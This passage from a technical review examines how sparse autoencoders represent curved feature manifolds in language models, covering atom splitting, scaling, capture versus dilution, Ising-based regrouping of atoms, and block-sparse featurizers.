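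Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for points spread evenly over a sphere, with $\lambda$ smaller than $r/\sqrt{q}$. Adding an atom in any direction within the subspace lowers the average loss, unless it duplicates or reverses an existing atom. They also show that if a dictionary contains spare copies of the perpendicular atoms, rotating one copy even slightly lowers the loss, so training would not necessarily settle at the compact solution. However, the proof assumes that every activation gets its best possible coefficients, which a trained encoder may not find, and it does not cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

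Splitting does occur in language models. In a published SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 atoms that respond selectively to month names. Twelve different atoms made the largest contribution at different points around the ring of months. This SAE has an L1 penalty and about 285 active atoms per token, so the penalty is a more likely cause of the splitting than a shortage of active atoms. The same pattern would appear if the months were separate features.

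### Whether common manifolds crowd out rare features

Splitting would do more harm if the extra atoms came at the expense of other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a supply of $N$ atoms that training divides among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss it causes when it has $n_i$ atoms. If each atom serves one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, training amounts to minimizing

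$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

A concept that is either present or absent needs one atom, and more would not help. If all concepts are like this, an SAE with $N$ atoms learns the $N$ most frequent ones. With a manifold, the SAE may keep assigning more atoms, because each one reduces the loss on that manifold a little further. If the manifold is very common, this small improvement can lower the total loss more than learning a new but rare concept would.

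Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ atoms represent it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one atom grows in proportion to the total number of atoms, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, increasing the number of atoms tenfold would increase the number of these features only about fivefold. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features. The other 97 million or so atoms represented the manifold.

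Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime. When they trained SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty on points from a circle of fixed radius, adding atoms kept lowering the loss slightly until the SAE had dozens. On some hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with $\beta$ near 0.05. But when they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, probably arranged in the same opposite pairs as in the four-atom circle. Real features seem to vary in intensity too, as the cone-like shape of GPT-2's weekdays suggests. The team regards this variation as probably the strongest argument against crowding out.

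The encoder may explain the difference. On a circle of fixed radius, a negative offset can confine an atom to a narrow arc, since only points near the atom's direction have a large enough dot product to activate it. When the radius varies, points farther out pass the same threshold at wider angles. Dalili and Mahdavi use the best possible coefficients, which don't have this limit, so their argument can favour extra atoms that a trained SAE cannot use. TopK compares atoms with one another, so the radius doesn't matter, but the toy experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU.

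Estimates of $\alpha$ are also uncertain. The team ranked atoms in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and took these to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, a value the model doesn't allow.

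They also looked for atoms that point in almost the same direction, which a finely tiled manifold should produce. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against an SAE tiling one circle with hundreds of atoms, but not against coarser tiling. Seven atoms evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, and the similarity exceeds 0.97 only with 26 or more atoms. An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but these may be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

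### Reconstruction error from layer to layer

If curvature makes activations hard to reconstruct, larger dictionaries should help less in layers where the activations are more curved. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For a given number of active atoms, they describe the error of a dictionary with $N$ atoms as

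$$L(N) = A\,N^{-\gamma} + B .$$

The exponent $\gamma$ measures how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows, and $B$ is the error that would remain however many atoms were added. Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, too few to separate $\gamma$ from $B$, so the main analysis sets $B$ to zero and fits an effective $\gamma$. Five-sixths of the way through the models, this effective $\gamma$ was about 0.15, so doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about a tenth.

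Zaher and colleagues then estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's activations from separate text. Across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in $\gamma$, and the error fell more slowly in layers with higher curvature. Curvature and dimension together also predicted $\gamma$ for blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit better than smooth functions of depth did, which is evidence against the correlation arising only because geometry changes with depth.

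In Gemma, dimension and curvature are strongly correlated. To separate their effects, the team built 150 synthetic manifolds and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active atoms on them. Among manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. This fits the geometry of the circle, because any $k$ active atoms can only produce points in a flat $k$-dimensional region, and a curved manifold bends out of that region.

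The evidence for a permanent floor is weaker. The team could fit one at only six layers, and Gemma Scope's dictionaries of different sizes had different training budgets. The measurements also describe the shape of a whole layer's activations, which combine many concepts, so they don't show how an SAE divides up any single concept.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied single concepts. By their definition, an SAE *captures* a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ with span dimension $q$, to precision $\varepsilon$, if some fixed set $S$ of at most $q$ atoms satisfies

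$$\Bigl\| m - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(m)\, D_i \Bigr\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The same few atoms have to serve every point, and only their coefficients change along the manifold.

An SAE that uses more than $q$ atoms can instead tile the manifold in one of two ways. In *shattering*, the atoms divide it into regions that barely overlap, as in the circles with one active atom. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the hippocampus, each of which is active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. In *dilution*, several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The atoms overlap redundantly, and no group of $q$ or fewer accounts for the whole shape. Capture, shattering and dilution can all give a low reconstruction error, so a low error doesn't show which one has occurred. Bhalla and colleagues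 use an Ising model, from physics, to regroup the atoms after training.

The limit of $q$ atoms is too strict for ReLU encoders. Two atoms with nonnegative coefficients reach only the wedge between them, so they cannot both capture a circle around the origin and switch off when the circle is absent. The four-atom circle fails the definition even though it is about as compact as such an encoder allows. A fairer limit would be about $2q$, the number the SAEs in both sets of toy experiments settled on when conditions allowed.

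Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Suppose that some group of exactly $q$ atoms spans the manifold's subspace, that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2q-1},$$

and that the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$. An idealized decoder then captures the manifold with an error of the same order as $\lambda$. For a circle, $\mu$ has to be below 1/3, and for a manifold that spans six dimensions, below 1/11. The idealized decoder keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure repeatedly picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, then refits all the coefficients.

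These conditions assume much of what one would want to prove. The theorem starts from a group of atoms that spans the manifold, but such compact groups do not appear in measurements of trained SAEs. The theorem also does not apply to the trained encoder, which computes all its coefficients in one step and cannot make them negative.

The condition on $\mu$ also rules out tiling. Any $q+1$ directions in a space of $q$ dimensions include two whose absolute cosine is at least $1/q$, which is above the permitted limit for $q \ge 2$, so no extra atom can lie in the manifold's subspace. The condition also excludes the opposite pairs that ReLU needs. Yet Dalili and Mahdavi showed that the L1 penalty favours such extra atoms. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary would be enough for capture, but not that training produces one.

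### A test with known shapes

To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues built activations from 48 manifolds they had chosen themselves: six versions each of a circle, sphere, torus, Möbius strip, Swiss roll, helix, flat disc and line segment. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same average size. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus very little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at once.

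Their main score, *restricted R²*, measures how well a few atoms reconstruct one manifold's contribution $m$ to the activations. For each manifold, they take the activations in which it is present and choose $n$ atoms one at a time, always the one whose direction explains the most remaining variance in $m$. They set all other coefficients to zero, decode the rest into a reconstruction $\hat{m}^{(n)}$, and compute

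$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat{m}^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar{m}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution. A score near 1 with $n = q$ indicates capture. The score uses the coefficients that the SAE actually produces when other manifolds are present, so it tests the encoder as well as the dictionary.

Restricted R² was highest with about four active atoms and fell with fewer or more. With fewer, the SAE shattered the manifolds across unrelated groups of atoms. With many more, redundant atoms became active at each point and diluted the manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, places dilution conceptually between shattering and capture. In this experiment, however, as the number of active atoms increased, dilution appeared after capture, once the SAE had more active atoms than it needed.

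The peak at four active atoms cannot mean full capture, because the eight shapes have an average span dimension of about 2.6, so four of them together need about ten coordinates. The Ising model separated the atoms into groups most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active, closer to the number required. The test was also easier than one on a language model would be. The span dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so the manifolds were not in superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, although their random subspaces did overlap.

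### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

For the language-model test, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five types: the standard design with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test concepts included ages, temperatures, days, colours, years, geographical coordinates, formality, sentence length and political bias.

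Restricted R², averaged over concepts and SAE types, rose as atoms were added and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifolds' span dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds, and say the total number of atoms involved is often about ten times the span dimension. ReLU alone cannot explain a gap that large, because pairs of opposite atoms would only double the number.

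They also plotted *tuning curves*, which show how strongly an atom responds at each position along a manifold. For the years, the ten leading atoms of each SAE responded smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges. Most SAEs had some atoms for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For the weekdays, different atoms dominated around different days. The borders between the atoms' regions depended on the encoder, with angular sectors for TopK and straight cuts for the L1 design.

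The Llama scores are harder to interpret than the synthetic ones, because nobody knows one manifold's true contribution to a real activation. The prompts mainly vary the concept, but anything else that varies with it can look like part of the manifold. For years, the last token is one such confound. The activations were recorded at that token, and Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the last token of "1987" is "7". An atom that responds every ten years may be detecting that token rather than a position on a curve of years. Such atoms would raise the atom count even if the SAE had captured the curve compactly. This makes the estimate of how many atoms a manifold takes less reliable, but it does not explain the overlapping ranges on concepts such as colour.

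### Unstable dictionaries, brittle steering and poor labels

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry explains three known problems with SAEs: dictionaries change from one training run to the next, steering with single atoms is unreliable, and automated descriptions of atoms are often poor. They have some evidence that it explains the unstable dictionaries, but much less for the other two problems.

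Instability could arise on a circle because eight evenly spaced atoms can all rotate by the same angle without changing the worst reconstruction error. Two equally good dictionaries may therefore have no atom in common. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAE types, the atoms' directions matched poorly, but the codes matched well on inputs from a single manifold. Some of the agreement between codes is unavoidable, because any two codes that reconstruct a manifold accurately must preserve its shape. A better test would train one SAE type several times. If this explanation is right, atoms for discrete concepts should be more stable across runs than atoms on manifolds.

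The argument about steering is also geometrically sound. On the weekday circle, adding Tuesday's atom to Monday at a strength of 1 gives a result that points halfway between the two days, at 1.8 times the normal radius. At a strength of 3, the result has moved 39 of the 51 degrees to Tuesday, but its radius is 3.7 times the normal one. Reaching Tuesday at the normal radius also requires removing Monday. The harm from the extra radius depends on whether later layers treat it as greater intensity or as an unfamiliar input. Bhalla and colleagues' steering experiment moved activations between neighbouring values, but they did not report a comparable experiment with single atoms.

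Goodfire gives the example of two atoms on the temperature manifold, labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels may be accurate, but neither shows that the atoms lie on one scale. A label can have this fault and still correctly predict when its atom is active. When Dalili and Mahdavi tested such predictions on GPT-2, ordinary SAEs scored 86% to 88%, while their own features, which group several directions, scored 83%. A small piece of a manifold can be easier to describe than the whole, so good labels for single atoms do not show that an SAE has kept a concept together.

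## Regrouping the features of a trained autoencoder

An SAE that dilutes a manifold still reconstructs it, so its atoms together preserve the shape. But the dictionary doesn't indicate which atoms belong together. Regrouping methods try to identify these groups after training.

Bhalla and colleagues explain that older algorithms for clustering activations directly don't apply here, because they assume that each data point lies on one subspace or manifold. An activation in the additive mixture is a sum of points from several, so it doesn't belong to a single cluster, and a method has to cluster the atoms instead.

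### Grouping atoms by direction

Engels and colleagues found the circles in GPT-2 by comparing the atoms' directions. The simplest form of their method links any two atoms whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set of atoms as a group. They expected this to work because the sparsity penalty favours many atoms in a feature's plane, each close to the next.

On a circle with $N$ evenly spaced atoms, neighbours have a cosine similarity of $\cos(2\pi/N)$. At a threshold of 0.7, eight atoms form one connected group, while seven remain separate. The atoms of the compact four-atom circle remain separate at any threshold above zero, because they are at right angles or opposite to each other. The method therefore works best when the SAE has tiled the manifold finely. Lowering the threshold would also group the atoms of coarser tilings, but it would risk merging unrelated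 groups, since a single accidental link is enough to join them.

The circles in GPT-2 show that the directions sometimes carry information about which atoms share a manifold, although Bhalla and colleagues argue that they carry no special information about this. Still, Engels and colleagues found few interpretable shapes, and they list a weak clustering technique among the possible reasons.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups atoms that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, even if they point in different directions within it. Among 16,384 atoms from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Levinson found 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 atoms whose contributions seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. The corners of such a shape could represent distinct states, such as first, second and third person, and the points between them could represent uncertainty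 about which state applies.

Levinson then tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single atom did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. A pass means the group carries more information than its best member. It doesn't show that the triangle is the right shape, because the test didn't compare the position inside the triangle with all the group's atoms used together. Steering gave weaker support, since only one of the eight real groups tested scored higher than every random group.

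Grouping atoms by the subspace they span can also miss atoms that belong together. Any two atoms span a plane, so if an SAE captured a circle with exactly two atoms, their directions would not distinguish them from any other pair. Evidence that they belong together would have to come from when they are active.

### From co-activation to couplings

Bhalla and colleagues take that evidence from an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later used for populations of neurons. They first reduce each code to on and off, with $s_i = 1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

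$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Bigr).$$

The *field* $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active in general. The *coupling* $J_{ij}$ is positive if atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states, given the states of all the other atoms.

Exact probabilities would require a sum over all $2^c$ possible patterns for $c$ atoms. The team avoids this by fitting only how well the model predicts each atom from the rest:

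$$\log \frac{P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j .$$

This amounts to one logistic regression per atom, with the constraint $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$ and a penalty against fitting noise.

An example with three atoms shows how a coupling differs from raw co-occurrence. Suppose atom A is active on recipes, B on temperatures and C on weights. A is active on 10% of tokens. B and C are each active on 80% of those tokens and 5% of the rest, independently of each other within each group. B and C then occur together on 6.6% of tokens, compared with 1.6% if they were unrelated, so a method based on co-occurrence would tend to group them. But once A's state is known, B's state gives no information about C's. The Ising model therefore sets $J_{BC} = 0$, while A has a coupling of 1.08 with each of the other two.

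This correction works only if the dictionary has an atom for recipes. Without A in the fit, $J_{BC}$ rises to 0.69, so a topic without its own atom can still couple unrelated manifolds. Even with A in the fit, B and C remain connected through it. They can be separated only if the temperature atoms are coupled more strongly to one another than to A.

A zero coupling means independence only if every pattern of activity is possible. A strict TopK code violates this condition because exactly $k$ atoms are active, so the states of all but one atom determine the state of the remaining one. BatchTopK, which the team used for its search in Llama, fixes only the average number of active atoms.

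### From couplings to a shape

The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE has represented a manifold. Capture gives positive couplings because the atoms are active together, and shattering gives negative ones because the atoms exclude each other. Dilution gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues summarize a group by the average sign of its couplings, which ranges from −1 to 1, and by how the group's size compares with the manifold's span dimension.

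The four-atom circle doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Each of its four pairs of neighbouring atoms is active together on a quarter of the circle and inactive whenever the circle is absent, so their couplings are positive. The atoms in each of the two opposite pairs are never active together, so their couplings are negative. The average sign is $(4-2)/6 = 1/3$, so the most compact code that a ReLU encoder allows has a mixed signature, as a diluted code does.

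The team applies the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into communities with strong internal links, to find the groups. They use the size of each coupling and ignore its sign, so that atoms that exclude each other can still end up in one community. Bhalla and colleagues found diluted manifolds in Llama, and these do not form clean communities. They therefore also check each group's codes for a sharp drop in variance after the first few principal components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

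The last step is to plot the shape. If the columns of $D_G$ are the atoms of group $G$ and none is a combination of the others, the part of an activation that lies in their span is

$$x_G = D_G\,(D_G^\top D_G)^{-1} D_G^\top x .$$

For days and colours, this projection reproduced the shape in the original activations more faithfully than either the group's coefficients or the partial reconstructions made from them did. A likely reason is that it bypasses the encoder's thresholds. But the projection also picks up anything else the model stores in the same directions, including on tokens where the manifold is absent.

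### Tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four simpler measures of how closely two atoms are related: the cosine similarity of their directions, conditional co-activation (the probability that one is active given that the other is), the correlation of their coefficients, and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often both are active with how often that would happen by chance. They used labelled data to pick the three leading atoms for each of colours, days and temperature, then checked which measures gave high values for atoms of the same concept and low values for atoms of different concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most cleanly, while cosine similarity and correlation did not separate them cleanly.

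The test is very small, with nine atoms making 36 pairs, only nine of which join atoms from the same concept. The team judged the result by eye from the patterns in a matrix. Conditional co-activation, which needs only counting, did about as well as the Ising model. The test may also have been too easy to show the Ising model's advantage, because colours, days and temperatures do not obviously occur together all the time.

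For the unsupervised search, the team used a layer-19 BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 atoms, 64 of them active on average. The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities. It also found a manifold that nobody had specified in advance, which encodes epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing, meaning the degree of measurement error and imprecision.

These selected successes show that the method can suggest new hypotheses, but not how many of its communities are real manifolds or how many manifolds it misses. For the uncertainty manifold, the evidence is its shape and interpretation. The next test is to move activations along it, as the team did for temperature and colour, and see whether the model's statements become more or less hedged.

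### Reading a circle from all the features at once

Testing whether the features together preserve a shape does not require grouping them. An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested this with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. The prompts were questions about which day comes a given number of days after another. In a two-dimensional plot, the transcoder's features formed a tighter circle of days than the raw activations did. The days also looked far more distinct by cosine similarity in the features than in the raw activations, where every pair of days had a similarity close to 1.

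Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic pointed out that much of this contrast came from how the two were compared. All the activations share a large average vector, which makes every pair look similar, and the transcoder's learned offsets can remove it. Subtracting the average from the activations eliminated most of the difference. The transcoder's features still had a cleaner order, with only neighbouring days having positive cosine similarities, as on a regular heptagon, while the activations tended to group Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Even in the features the spacing was uneven, with gaps between neighbouring days ranging from 9% to 28% of the way around the circle.

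### Whether groups are steadier than atoms

Regrouping would be more useful if groups stayed the same across training runs while individual atoms changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted an atom as recurring in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of atoms recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

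The unstable atoms lay in a similar region of activation space in every run. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies, was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. The leading directions of the unstable atoms from one run also closely approximated the region occupied by those from another. To show how this could arise, the team created synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run, but the atoms for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

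This supports the idea that several sets of atoms can describe one subspace, but it provides little evidence about individual manifolds. In GPT-2, 59% of the full space is more than 450 dimensions, far more than a circle of weekdays would occupy. The unstable atoms also had little effect on the model's predictions, and their descriptions mostly concerned spelling, capitalization and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not explain every unstable atom.

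Part of the instability comes from short training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching atoms rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, however, about 8% of atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

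A threshold of 0.7 could hide the instability that manifolds should cause. If two runs each tile a circle with the same number of evenly spaced atoms (at least four), every atom lies within 45° of a counterpart and counts as recurring, even if one tiling is rotated relative to the other. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for such near misses in the small model Pythia-70m. Atoms with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones, as expected if the matches were near misses. But the matched atoms were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

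The individual atoms in crowded regions therefore seem to reappear, which is evidence against the view that SAEs divide manifolds at arbitrary places. This may be because text does not cover a circle evenly. Plain weekday names, for example, sit at seven fixed points, so a tiling of the circle can rotate only a little. None of these studies checked whether the groups themselves reappear. A direct test would be to run the Ising method on SAEs trained from different seeds and compare the communities it finds.

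### Where regrouping breaks down

Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Their main concern is *mixed selectivity*, in which one atom responds to several unrelated things and so links groups that should be separate. The Louvain algorithm also puts each atom in exactly one community, so if two manifolds share an atom, it will be missing from the group for at least one of them.

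Regrouping can also go wrong when concepts merely occur together. On synthetic data, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports that two activity-based regrouping methods recovered shapes less well when concepts were correlated, with scores falling from 0.60 to 0.41 and from 0.65 to 0.59. The same team had tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models, "without great success". In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn similarly that in networks of broad and specialized features, co-occurrence, similar directions and redundancy can each be mistaken for a real relation.

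Mutual exclusion is ambiguous as well. Atoms for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active on the same token, but the same is true of atoms for Monday and a programming keyword. Detecting mutual exclusion also takes a lot of data. In the Llama SAE, the average atom is active on one token in 512, so two unrelated atoms of average frequency are both active on only about one token in 260,000. Distinguishing mutually exclusive atoms from unrelated ones therefore takes millions of tokens, and a hundred times as many if both atoms are ten times rarer.

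The computation grows with the square of the dictionary size. The synthetic SAEs had 512 atoms and about 131,000 possible couplings. The Llama SAE has about 537 million possible couplings, twice the number of weights in its encoder and decoder combined. Goodfire doubts that processing an SAE's directions after training is the most efficient approach, and says it is developing architectures to find manifolds directly.

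## Block-sparse featurizers

A *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) groups its directions into blocks of a fixed size from the start, and each block is active or inactive as a whole. This is meant to make regrouping unnecessary. Fel and colleagues derived the approach from the additive mixture of manifolds, built three versions, and tested them on synthetic data and vision models.

### Earlier uses of groups

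Statisticians faced a similar problem in regression, where a categorical variable such as region enters as several columns of zeros and ones. The *lasso*, which adds an L1 penalty, can keep one of these columns and drop the others, although the question is usually whether region matters at all. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed the *group lasso*, which penalizes the length of each group's coefficient vector and so keeps or drops all of a group's coefficients together. They objected that the ordinary lasso often selects more variables than necessary and that its solution can change with the perpendicular axes chosen to describe a group.

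A related idea comes from models of the visual cortex, where *complex cells* respond to stripes of a given orientation regardless of exactly where the light and dark bands fall. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, reproduced this behaviour with *independent subspace analysis*. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from wildlife photographs, reduced each patch to 160 numbers, and divided that space into 40 perpendicular subspaces of four dimensions each. They trained the subspaces so that the length of a patch's projection onto each one was usually near zero and occasionally large.

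The four directions in each subspace ended up with the same orientation and stripe width but differed in where the stripes fell. The length of the projection therefore shows that the pattern is present, regardless of where its stripes fall. Hyvärinen and Hoyer wanted this invariance, so they used only the length. A BSF also keeps the position within the subspace. Because it has far more blocks than could all be at right angles to each other, it needs to select a few for each activation.

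Signal processing researchers had already studied that kind of selection for dictionaries known in advance. In *Block-Sparsity* (2008), Eldar and Bölcskei analysed a procedure that picks one block at a time, and proved that it recovers a signal made from $k$ blocks in at most $k$ steps if the blocks overlap little enough. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (Bach, Mairal and colleagues, 2011) reviews the wider field of structured sparsity, which also covers groups that share variables. BSFs use the simplest case, in which each coordinate belongs to one block, but must learn the blocks from the activations.

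### From subspaces to a penalty on active blocks

Fel and colleagues argue that block sparsity follows from the additive mixture of manifolds once one makes a few further assumptions. They first assume that each concept's manifold lies in a flat subspace of $b$ dimensions, with $b$ much smaller than $d$. Let the columns of $D_g$ be $b$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace for concept $g$. Every point on the manifold is then $D_g z_g$ for some list $z_g$ of $b$ coordinates, and an activation is

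$$x = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g + \varepsilon .$$

Here $z_g = 0$ for every inactive concept, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction.

The next assumption concerns how probable each code is before anyone has seen the activation. Each block is off with probability $1-p$ and on with probability $p$, independently of the others. When a block is on, its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ around the origin. If this ball has volume $V$, an inactive block adds $\log(1-p)$ to the log-probability of the code, and an active one adds $\log p - \log V$. Switching a block on therefore lowers the log-probability by

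$$\log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V\right),$$

wherever in the ball its coordinates lie.

The last step is to combine this with the activation. The noise term makes codes with a large reconstruction error less probable, in proportion to the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$ on the logarithmic scale. By Bayes' rule, the two terms add. After multiplying by $-\sigma^2$ and dropping constants, the most probable code is the one that minimizes

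$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda\, N(z), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V\right),$$

where $N(z)$ is the number of active blocks. A block costs $\lambda$ if it is active at all, and using all $b$ of its coordinates costs no more than using one. Selection between blocks is therefore sparse, while the position inside each active block is unrestricted, except that it must stay in the ball.

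If all the subspaces were perpendicular to one another, the best code would be easy to find. The coordinates of $x$ in block $g$ are $D_g^\top x$, and switching that block on lowers the first term by half their squared length. This reduction exceeds the penalty $\lambda$ when the length is more than $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. For example, suppose one concept in 32 is active, blocks have two dimensions, $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.046, and a block should be active if its coordinates have a length of more than 0.30.

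When the subspaces overlap, whether a block improves the reconstruction enough to justify its sparsity penalty depends on which other blocks are active. No efficient method is known for finding the best set in general, and there are about 10.7 million ways to choose just 4 blocks out of 128. Practical BSFs therefore approximate the best set, and they differ mainly in how they do so.

The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than its size. An inactive block has a definite probability, but each position of an active block has only a probability density, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. Halving the unit multiplies $V$ by $2^b$, which changes how strongly the formula penalises active blocks even though the data are the same. Fel and colleagues say that larger blocks automatically face a higher threshold because $V$ grows as $R^b$, but this also depends on the unit,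 since it holds only if $R$ is large enough in the chosen unit. In practice, people who train BSFs set the sparsity level directly instead of computing $\lambda$ from this formula.

The uniform ball is not an essential assumption either. A Gaussian distribution inside the active blocks gives the same count of blocks plus a penalty on their squared length. A density that falls off exponentially with length gives the group lasso's penalty. Independence between blocks is a stronger assumption, since many concepts in real data occur together.

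### Why only a block's length matters

The axes inside a block are arbitrary. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection in $b$ dimensions, replacing $z_g$ with $Q z_g$ and $D_g$ with $D_g Q^\top$ leaves the contribution $D_g z_g$ unchanged. To reflect the concept rather than the choice of axes, a penalty must have the same value at $z_g$ and $Q z_g$. Because a rotation or reflection can take any point to any other point at the same distance from the origin, the penalty can depend only on the length $\|z_g\|$.

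For example, a block with the code $(3,4)$ has length 5. If we rotate its axes so that one points along the contribution, the code becomes $(5,0)$. The L1 penalty on the coordinates would fall from 7 to 5, and the number of nonzero coordinates would fall from two to one. Penalizing either quantity would favor particular axes for reasons unrelated to the concept. Yuan and Lin raised the same objection to the ordinary lasso.

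The choice of penalty also affects tiling. The L1 penalty favours extra atoms on a circle, whereas a penalty on the length of a block's code is the same at every point on the circle. Once a block spans the circle's plane, this penalty does not favour adding another, although BSFs still split some manifolds between blocks in practice. Penalising the number of active blocks also favours merging concepts, because two one-dimensional concepts that are active together incur a penalty of $2\lambda$ in separate blocks but only $\lambda$ in a shared one.

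A ReLU would make the axes matter again. Because coordinates could not be negative, a block with $b$ perpendicular directions would reach only a cone covering $1/2^b$ of its subspace, or a quarter of the plane when $b = 2$. A circle around the origin would then need several blocks, or one block with redundant directions. BSFs avoid this by omitting the ReLU and allowing negative coordinates. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account by Fel, Kowal and Byun, says that removing the ReLU matters in all versions. The paper's main experimental support is a repair to SMixAE, a related featurizer, but the repair also changed the selection rule, so it does not isolate the effect of the ReLU.

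Signed coordinates have a drawback for one-dimensional concepts. A negative coefficient reverses the direction, so one block can represent two opposite concepts, and the block's length alone does not distinguish them.

### Three designs

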